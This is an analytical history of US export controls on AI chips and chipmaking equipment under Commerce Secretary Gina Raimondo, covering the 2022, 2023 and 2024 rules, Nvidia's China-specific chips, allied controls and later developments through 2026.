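# Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department and AI Chip Export Controls, 2021 to 2025

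## The Commerce Department's powers and the October 2022 rule

Gina Raimondo, a venture capitalist who became governor of Rhode Island, served as US Secretary of Commerce from 3 March 2021 to 20 January 2025, according to the Department of Commerce's biography, *Gina M. Raimondo*. Under her, the department wrote the rules that cut China off from the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and from many of the machines that make them. The first rule came out on 7 October 2022, and the rules of October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025 amended it or built on it.

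AI developers train large models on thousands of processors working together, and a handful of companies supply the world's best ones. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in plants that run partly on American machines. By controlling the use of these designs and machines, the U.S. government can keep finished chips from buyers in China even if the chips never enter the United States.

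The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which President Trump signed that August as part of the annual defence law. BIS lists controlled goods on the Commerce Control List and foreign organisations on the Entity List. A company needs a government export licence to send a controlled good to a restricted country, or US-controlled goods to a listed organisation.

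The Act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. BIS used this exemption for the October 2022 rule, which took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October. The public could comment only afterwards.

### Who made the policy

Three officials under Raimondo ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Alan Estevez, its head, had spent most of a 36-year career at the Defense Department. Thea Kendler oversaw rules and licences, and Matthew Axelrod oversaw enforcement. The BIS press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) includes statements from all three but none from Raimondo.

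Her absence fits the most detailed reporting on the rule's origins, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. In that account, the idea came from outside government. A congressionally mandated commission on AI recommended chip controls in 2021, as had researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. By 2021 several of these people worked in the White House, on the National Security Council or in the science office. They had instructions, dating from the presidential transition, to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Jake Sullivan, the National Security Advisor, backed them, and they extended the plan to AI chips. Former officials described one of them, Tarun Chhabra, as a key architect who won agreement from Commerce, Defense, Energy and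 State. President Biden asked for narrow, "surgical" controls and had approved the plan by early 2022.

Estevez gave a different account at the time. In *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of a Center for a New American Security event, he called the rule "business as usual at BIS" and part of a China review that he had announced to Congress in July 2022. Biden had approved the controls months earlier, which suggests that they did not originate in the review. Commerce supplied the legal authority and drafted the rule. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra's group worked with existing laws but "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

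Raimondo's clearest personal contribution to the first rule was recruiting Estevez. By his account, she wanted someone who would approach the job from a national security perspective, and he pointed out that he was not an export-control lawyer. He also named her and Sullivan among those who called allied governments that October.

These accounts should be treated with some caution, because many of the magazine's sources spoke anonymously and people who worked on a famous policy have reason to claim credit for it. But an episode from 2023 also suggests that Commerce, which issued every rule, could not decide the limits alone. While officials were revising the chip threshold, Raimondo's department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to one the revision was about to ban. The White House and the three other departments involved rejected the idea, one person told the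 magazine, though Raimondo supported other parts of the tightening.

Commerce also shares its formal powers with other departments. State, Defense and Energy review licence applications alongside it. Commerce chairs the committee that decides who goes on the Entity List, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to change or remove one.

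### The letters to Nvidia and AMD, and the chip test

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company simply by notifying it. In August 2022 officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences for its two flagship AI chips, the A100 and the H100, which was about to enter full production. AMD came under similar restrictions. China had just staged large military exercises around Taiwan in response to a visit by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises created an "enabling environment" for the controls but did not cause them. News of the restrictions broke on 1 September. The partial disclosure caused weeks of confusion, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

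The October rule replaced the letters, which bound only the companies that received them, with a test for any maker's chips. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created one control category for chips (3A090) and another for computers that contain them (4A090). A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two conditions.

One condition concerned interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, adding up both directions and all connections except those to volatile memory. The other concerned raw computing power:

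processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The threshold was 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. BIS later named this product total processing performance (TPP). The measure includes bit length because the same hardware can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so a count of operations alone would overstate the performance of a chip that works with short numbers. In BIS's own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. BIS uses the theoretical peak that the manufacturer advertises, but excludes the inflated rates that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

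Nvidia's A100 performs up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992 (624 × 8), 4 percent above the computing threshold. Its interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second equals the bandwidth threshold. BIS therefore very likely chose the numbers with the A100 in mind.

The bandwidth condition makes sense for a rule aimed at large clusters, where processors must constantly exchange results. But because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a designer could keep all of a chip's computing power and avoid the controls by slowing its connections. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which it made for China.

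A chip that met the test needed a licence for China, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. BIS expected the chip and computer controls to bring about 1,600 extra applications a year. Estevez explained to CNAS that the number of refusals is a poor measure of how strict such a policy is, because companies that expect a refusal do not apply.

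### Chips made outside the United States

A control on exports from America would have achieved little by itself, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The first Trump administration had learned this with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. It put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and suppliers argued that goods not shipped from America were not American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, explained the rule's reach in remarks republished by CSET: "every foundry on the planet uses U.S. tools at least in part".

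The October 2022 rule included three foreign direct product rules. The advanced computing version covers items that meet three conditions. The item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or be made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. It must be a chip, computer or component that meets the chip test. The seller must also know that it is going to China or into equipment going to China, and in export law "know" includes being aware of a high probability. This version also covers manufacturing designs from companies headquartered in China, regardless of where the finished chip is going. Estevez said that, in practice, a Chinese company could no longer have TSMC make a chip of this class and ship it to China.

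The supercomputer version depended on where a part would be used. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Suppliers needed a licence for a foreign-made part if they knew it would go into such a machine in China, or would help to build or repair one, even if the part was far below the 4,800 threshold. This blocked the option of building a very large machine from many modest chips, at least for machines dense enough to meet the definition.

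The last version applied to 28 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. They included seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology, the chip designer Phytium, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. The 28 already needed licences for US-controlled goods, but this requirement had not covered many supercomputer parts that were based on American technology and made outside the United States. BIS now extended it to a wide range of foreign-made items if one of the 28 was a party to the deal or the item was going into something that one of them made or bought. Changing an Entity List entry takes a unanimous vote, so every department on the committee must have agreed to the change.

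### Chip plants and the people who run them

China could also try to make its own advanced chips, and the other half of the rule was about preventing that. BIS added certain chipmaking equipment to the control list. Estevez counted 11 or so tools, all of which only American companies made at the time. It then went further and required a licence for *any* item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that it would help to develop or produce chips at an advanced plant in China. A plant counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

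- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

BIS set a presumption of denial for licence applications to supply Chinese-owned plants, and reviewed those for multinationals' plants in China case by case. The rule also covered parts that Chinese firms would need to build chipmaking equipment themselves. It did not restrict older kinds of chip, such as the 28-nanometre chips that Estevez said were used in washing machines. To avoid abruptly disrupting supply chains, BIS issued a temporary general licence that let companies from outside China and other restricted countries keep assembling and testing controlled chips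 there until April 2023, if the final customers were elsewhere.

The boldest legal step was to restrict what Americans could do. The 2018 Act lets BIS control how "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies) support certain activities abroad, chiefly nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. Before 2022 the restriction generally applied only to people who knew that their work served one of those ends. BIS argued that this test no longer worked for China, where the policy of military-civil fusion deliberately mixes civilian and military industry. It gave public notice that Americans needed a licence to ship, service or arrange supplies for advanced chip production in China, even if the goods were entirely foreign and nobody could tell what the chips were for. An American engineer tuning a machine there that makes phone processors thus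 came under a power that Congress wrote with weapons programmes in mind. Estevez told CNAS that he was "not trying to go after the billing clerk" and wanted to stop those who made decisions or worked on the production lines. He did not know how many Americans had left their jobs because of the rule.

Companies needed help understanding the rules, and Kendler had received more than 100 written questions before her public briefing on 13 October (Kendler 2022). Axelrod's office published a separate rule on the same day as the main one. If a foreign government prevented BIS from checking how a company was using American goods, BIS could put the company on a warning list after 60 days and begin the process of moving it to the Entity List 60 days after that.

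### The stated reasons and China's objection

BIS justified the rule on military and human-rights grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also wrote that China was using AI surveillance tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". Its most specific example, which predated the AI boom, was the National University of Defense Technology's use of American processors in two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, that BIS believed were supporting nuclear weapons work.

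Sullivan had described a larger aim three weeks earlier, in a speech on 16 September. According to a later summary by JD Supra, a legal news site, he said the United States used to be content with staying "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. That goal applies to a whole industry and is difficult to pursue without holding back civilian companies too. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, raised this with Estevez at the CNAS event and suggested that the damage to China's economy might exceed the damage to its military. Estevez replied that economic effects could be a consideration but that national security would outweigh them, and that the rule covered only the top end of the chip business.

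China's complaint is essentially that the security argument is a pretext. Axelrod told The Wire China in 2025 that China says Washington uses export controls for economic leverage, a charge the Biden administration always denied. Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese officials directly asked Raimondo to reduce the controls when she visited Beijing in August 2023.

### What Raimondo thought controls could do

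Raimondo publicly defended the export controls in December 2023, saying "We cannot let China get these chips", and asked for more money to enforce them (Martin, 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). She said Nvidia could sell China AI chips for commercial uses, but not the most powerful ones, "which would enable China to train their frontier models" (ExecutiveGov, *Gina Raimondo on Permissible Sale of Nvidia's AI Chips to China*). In Manila in March 2024, she promised to "do whatever it takes", including widening the controls, to keep the most sophisticated American technology from China's military (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024, *U.S. will 'do whatever it takes' to curb China's access*).

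A month before leaving office, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" (Ward and Fitch, *Raimondo*, 2024). She said the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that put about $53 billion into American chip manufacturing and research, "matters more than export controls". Asia Times quoted another phrase from the interview, "speed bumps", and reported her remarks as something of a reversal.

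Raimondo explained herself in January 2025 in *Outgoing Commerce chief*, from the public radio programme Marketplace. She said export controls had "meaningfully slowed" China's progress in leading-edge chips, but compared them to tugging on a rival's shirt in a running race. That slows the other runner a little, she said, but you still have to run faster. Estevez interpreted her remark the same way in a June 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He said they both believed that the controls had a time limit, and that a control would be pointless once China could make something as good.

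On this reading, most of her statements are consistent. She could think it possible to keep a particular chip from China but hopeless to try to stop China from ever making one as good. If the aim is to preserve America's lead, slowing China and speeding up America both help, and she thought speeding up America helped more.

In Ward and Fitch's summary, Raimondo thought the restrictions had not held back China's progress. That contradicts what she told Marketplace a few weeks later, but the words they quoted do not go as far as their summary. Hawkins and Diaz (2024) reported in *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'* that in April 2024 she had also pointed to the technology gap in Huawei's latest phone as a sign that the administration's policy was working. But China was already behind before 2022, so the gap is evidence for the controls only if it is wider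 than it would have been without them.

Raimondo's comparison of the controls with the CHIPS Act also deserves some suspicion. The Act pays for factories in the United States, while the controls keep products and machines out of China, so ranking them depends on which problem one has in mind. Raimondo was not a neutral judge either, since by the end of her term her department had, by its own count, awarded about $34 billion of the Act's manufacturing money.

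The most important tension for policy was over how much revenue the controls should be allowed to cost American companies. Estevez had said in 2022 that "we do not balance trade with national security". Raimondo told Marketplace that "it's a balance, and you have to be practical", and that she never wanted to deny American companies revenue, although she had no trouble telling them that they could not sell something China would use against Americans. If the account of the 2023 threshold debate is right, they differed in substance as well as tone. By that account, her department proposed letting Nvidia keep selling an A800-class chip, but the proposal lost. Within months of making it, she was defending a tighter government line than she had wanted and telling the public that China could not have these chips.

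Since leaving office, Raimondo has been a distinguished fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. She has also co-chaired its task force on economic security with Justin Muzinich, a Treasury official under Trump, and James Taiclet, the head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin. The subtitle of the group's report, *U.S. Economic Security: Winning the Race for Tomorrow's Technologies* (Muzinich, Raimondo and colleagues, 2025), is close to her own image of the runners. The report is weak evidence of her present views on chip controls because the Council asks task force members to endorse only a report's general thrust. She did not respond when The Wire China asked her for comment in 2025 for its history of the controls.

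## Nvidia's chips for China and the October 2023 update

Within about a month of the October 2022 rule, Nvidia had a chip for China that complied with it. The A800 was an A100 that kept all its computing power but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 followed in 2023, with the computing power of an H100 and connections cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Both chips were below the rule's bandwidth threshold, so most Chinese customers could buy them without a licence.

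The slower connections were not much of a handicap for AI. When thousands of chips train a model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and slower connections lengthen only the exchanges. If a cluster of H100s spent a tenth of its time on exchanges, those exchanges would take 2.25 times as long on H800s (900 ÷ 400), and the whole run would take about an eighth longer. Programmers can reduce this delay by having the chips calculate while data is moving. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report of December 2024 describes reserving part of each chip to manage data traffic and capping the number of servers that handled any one fragment of text.

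The U.S. government had reached a similar view by October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its revised chip rule that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### The new chip test

BIS announced the revision on 17 October 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. It dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, kept total processing performance (TPP) and added a second measure:

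performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic dies, in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon. The whole area of each advanced logic die counts, but separate memory stacks do not, as CSET explained in a guide to the rule. A chip designed or marketed for data centres now needed a licence for China if it met either of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more

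Below that was a band of chips that needed only a notification:

- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92

A company had to notify BIS before shipping one of these to China. The government then had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a full licence. CSET called this an expedited licence and noted that nobody outside government knew the standard for approving one.

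The density measure was meant to stop a different workaround. If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could wire the four back together. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would stay at about 19. BIS could have lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600 instead, but CSET pointed out that this would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Older chips need more silicon and more power to do the same work, and density separates them from the new ones.

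The arithmetic for Nvidia's chips uses each one's peak rate for 8-bit operations:

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
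| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Removing the bandwidth condition was enough to capture the A800 and H800, because both already had a total processing performance above 4,800. Administration officials, however, said the density threshold would capture them, according to Export Compliance Daily.

The H20, which Nvidia designed after the revision, falls narrowly outside both notification bands. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the first band, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would put it in the second. Nvidia stayed under both limits by using a die as large as the H100's with much of the computing circuitry disabled. If the same performance had come from a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the company would have had to notify BIS of each Chinese order.

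The H20 was also a better product than one would expect from its TPP. The October 2023 test no longer counted the speed of connections between chips, so Nvidia restored the full speed. The test also had no limit on memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. With 15 percent of the H100's computing power, the H20 was a poor choice for training, but running a finished model often depends more on memory speed than on computing power.

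The rules were looser for gaming chips. A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres was exempt if its TPP was below 4,800, and needed only a notification if it was above that. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, and the company soon released a slightly slower version for China that scored below 4,800.

### Other countries and foreign subsidiaries

BIS also wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips abroad. The revision extended the 2022 chip controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS would normally approve licences for most of these countries, so the requirement mainly let it see who was buying. It would normally refuse licences for countries under a US arms embargo.

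The update also introduced a control based on where the buyer's parent company had its headquarters, a kind of control CSET said BIS had never before used against circumvention. Sellers now needed a licence to supply the most powerful data-centre chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. In CSET's examples, BIS would probably approve H100s for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, and refuse them for Alibaba's Saudi subsidiary. It would decide case by case on sales to Tencent's German subsidiary.

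Two further measures concerned Chinese chip designers. BIS put two of them and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, on the Entity List. It also told chip manufacturers to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, because a manufacturer cannot easily tell from a design file how a chip will score.

The revision left one large gap. A Chinese company could no longer buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could still rent time on someone else's. BIS asked cloud providers for comments on how to regulate such rentals. CSET predicted that officials would probably deal with the gap within the year.

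### Raimondo's warning and the case against it

Raimondo was more publicly involved in this rule than in the original. Her statement came first in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). She promised to "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions" while limiting unintended effects on trade.

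By December Nvidia had designed three more chips for China, and Raimondo was blunter. She told the Reagan National Defense Forum that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way that let China do AI, she was going to "control it the very next day". Martin also reported that she described some of the chip executives in the audience as "a little cranky" about lost revenue and told them, "Such is life." She complained that BIS had a budget of only $200 million, about the price of a few fighter jets.

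Dylan Dean, a software engineer, attacked the speech in *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*, published in The National Interest. He argued that a numerical threshold sets what companies may sell, so it made no sense to threaten a company for staying under it. If the threshold was wrong, he said, that was the department's mistake, and changing it at once would waste the money spent on the new design.

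Dean has a point about predictability, since a threshold is useful to industry only if it stays fixed long enough to design a product. But BIS cared about the ability to train powerful models and used TPP as a proxy for it. A company that designs to the exact number will tend to find where the proxy fails. With her threat, Raimondo was trying to make companies respect the rule's purpose as well as the number. She didn't carry it out, and Nvidia sold the H20 in China for the rest of her term.

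Nvidia objects that the controls create foreign competitors, because Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones and put their money and software into improving them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). BIS had heard versions of this argument in public comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter warned that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts, but BIS declined to narrow the rules.

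One reply is that the chip controls were meant to work alongside controls on chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists three aims of the 2022 and 2023 rules: denying China advanced AI chips, stopping it from making substitutes, and limiting the damage to American firms by allowing sales of weaker products. A captive market helps a Chinese chip designer only if someone can manufacture its chips in quantity, and the equipment controls are meant to prevent that.

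Events in 2026 are another reason to doubt Nvidia's remedy of selling China better chips. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell a much better chip, Beijing restricted imports of it to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Nvidia can answer that the controls led Beijing to seek that independence, which may well be true. But if so, Nvidia has already largely lost the market, and selling better chips now would not win it back.

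### The effect on Chinese AI developers

The most direct testimony comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Liang had no obvious motive to flatter American policy, so his statement is good evidence that the controls constrained DeepSeek, though it doesn't show how much time or performance the company lost.

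Six months later DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the underlying model, on H800s, which are several times as powerful as H20s and which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore mainly evidence that the 2022 test was weak, and much weaker evidence about the 2023 test, which did not affect chips that China already had. Many people nevertheless concluded that the controls had failed. Jeanne Shaheen (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that DeepSeek had built the model with H20s and that China's reliance on the most advanced chips was diminishing.

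Smuggling is harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate supports the claim that enforcement had serious gaps, but its range is too wide to show whether smuggled chips were a minor supplement or a large part of China's supply.

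In the year to January 2025, Nvidia reported $17.1 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, up from $10.3 billion the year before, so the 2023 rule did not stop its lawful business there from growing. China's share of total revenue fell from 17 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster. Some commentators have treated Nvidia's Singapore revenue, $23.7 billion that year, as a sign of smuggling. Nvidia says that many customers use Singapore for invoicing and that actual shipments there were under 2 percent of revenue. Billing data cannot show where a chip ended up, so these numbers neither prove nor rule out diversion.

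The research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The best of them were still some months behind in late 2026. Money, talent and the ease of copying published methods all affect the gap, and chips bought before a rule remain useful for years after it, so the gap does not measure the effect of export controls alone.

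### The H20 and H200 under Trump

In April 2025 the Trump administration did what Raimondo had threatened and told Nvidia it needed licences to sell the H20 to China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration reversed the decision. Shaheen complained in her letter that the administration had apparently obtained nothing in return. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales to China, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying, and little trade followed.

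In December 2025 Trump went much further, saying he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP of 15,832 is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the licensing threshold set under Raimondo. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class, subject to security conditions. The arrangement routed the chips through the United States, where the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

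By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. These figures come from a House committee, reported in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). They include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

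Despite the approvals, Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, China began to license imports for ByteDance and Tencent but required them to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

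Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 each, but AI chips of this kind cost tens of thousands of dollars, so either Nvidia booked most of those sales in another period or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters's sources believed.

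### Closing the rental gap

The rental problem officials identified in 2023 remained largely unresolved for three years. It became a scandal in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese firms. Investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Huang resigned that month amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. He was back in his job before December.

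The new rule came within days and took effect on 19 November. Renting a chip remotely is not an export in the ordinary sense, so BIS controlled the chip itself. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold equals about 758 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3, at 32 million TPP, would have been well over it.

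The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should matter mainly to operators that want to buy the next generation of chips.

Commerce did not write the 2026 rule on China's remote access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted by Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen that before. The White House also shaped the chip rules in Raimondo's time, but her department wrote them.

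Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further chip restrictions were needed, but Congress seems to disagree. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

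## Allied governments and the December 2024 rules on equipment and memory

Companies outside the United States make some of what China would need to produce its own advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron compete with American ones in many other kinds of chipmaking equipment. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which every advanced AI chip needs.

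If Washington restricted only its own companies, foreign competitors could take their Chinese orders. An American official told Reuters after the October 2022 rule that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". In December 2024, Raimondo said, "I have to make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

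In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to limit exports of EUV machines, reportedly by showing it classified intelligence, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston. But ASML kept selling China deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips if the manufacturer adds enough extra steps.

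The October 2022 rule was a gamble because American toolmakers lost Chinese business before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to anything. In late January 2023 the three governments reached a deal, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls that March. From July, Japan required licences for 23 types of equipment used for cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and inspection. From September, the Netherlands required licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines and some deposition tools. The Dutch relied on an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security, and the Japanese relied on a trade law from 1949. This let both countries act without going through the Wassenaar Arrangement,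 the main international forum for agreeing on which goods to control, where Russia can block additions and adding an item can take up to three years.

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government named China. The Dutch trade minister called her country's policy "country-neutral", and her Japanese counterpart said he had no particular country in mind. American officials normally refused license applications, but the Dutch promised to judge them case by case, and Reuters reported that Japan would not presume denial either.

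Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official, described three more gaps to a Senate committee in February 2023. Dutch and Japanese engineers could still work in advanced Chinese chip plants, while Americans needed a licence. Neither country would have anything like the Entity List for Chinese chip companies. And neither would specifically restrict supplies to Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking equipment.

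The allies also had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so their companies could avoid a control by producing elsewhere. In 2019, for example, Japan began requiring licences to sell certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and a World Bank analysis found that Japanese producers moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

CSIS argues that weak laws explain only part of the difference, because both governments had shown that they could control equipment when they wanted to. It attributes the rest to a lack of political will, poor American diplomacy or both.

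The delay between announcement and enforcement gave China time to import more chipmaking equipment. It imported $5 billion worth in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data. China still took about half of Japan's equipment sales in the first three quarters of 2024, though much of that could have been for older kinds of chip.

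### The equipment rules of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before Raimondo left office, BIS published two more rules. They covered 24 types of equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Most of the 140 were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, which partly addressed Wolf's third gap. BIS also clarified that its controls apply to software keys, so a newly listed company could not simply renew its access to American design software it already used.

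Several of the controls targeted multipatterning, a technique in which a plant prints a dense layer in several passes because its DUV machine cannot print it in one. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading maker of processors, uses this technique to produce 7-nanometre chips without EUV.

The boldest legal step was a pair of new foreign direct product rules. Earlier versions depended on whether American technology or equipment had produced the item itself, while the new ones also count its components. A machine that a Japanese company designs and builds in Japan can fall under US jurisdiction if it is on the relevant list and contains a chip from a plant that uses American equipment. American tools are so common in chip plants that BIS told exporters to treat even one chip inside a listed machine as a warning sign that the rule applies. In its paper on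 the package, CSIS concluded that BIS could conceivably use this approach to control all the world's chipmaking equipment.

One of the two rules covers the most advanced equipment going to anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country. The other covers a much longer list, including tools that also make older chips, but only if a named organisation is involved. The list of organisations initially had 16 entries, including affiliates of SMIC, according to the law firm Covington.

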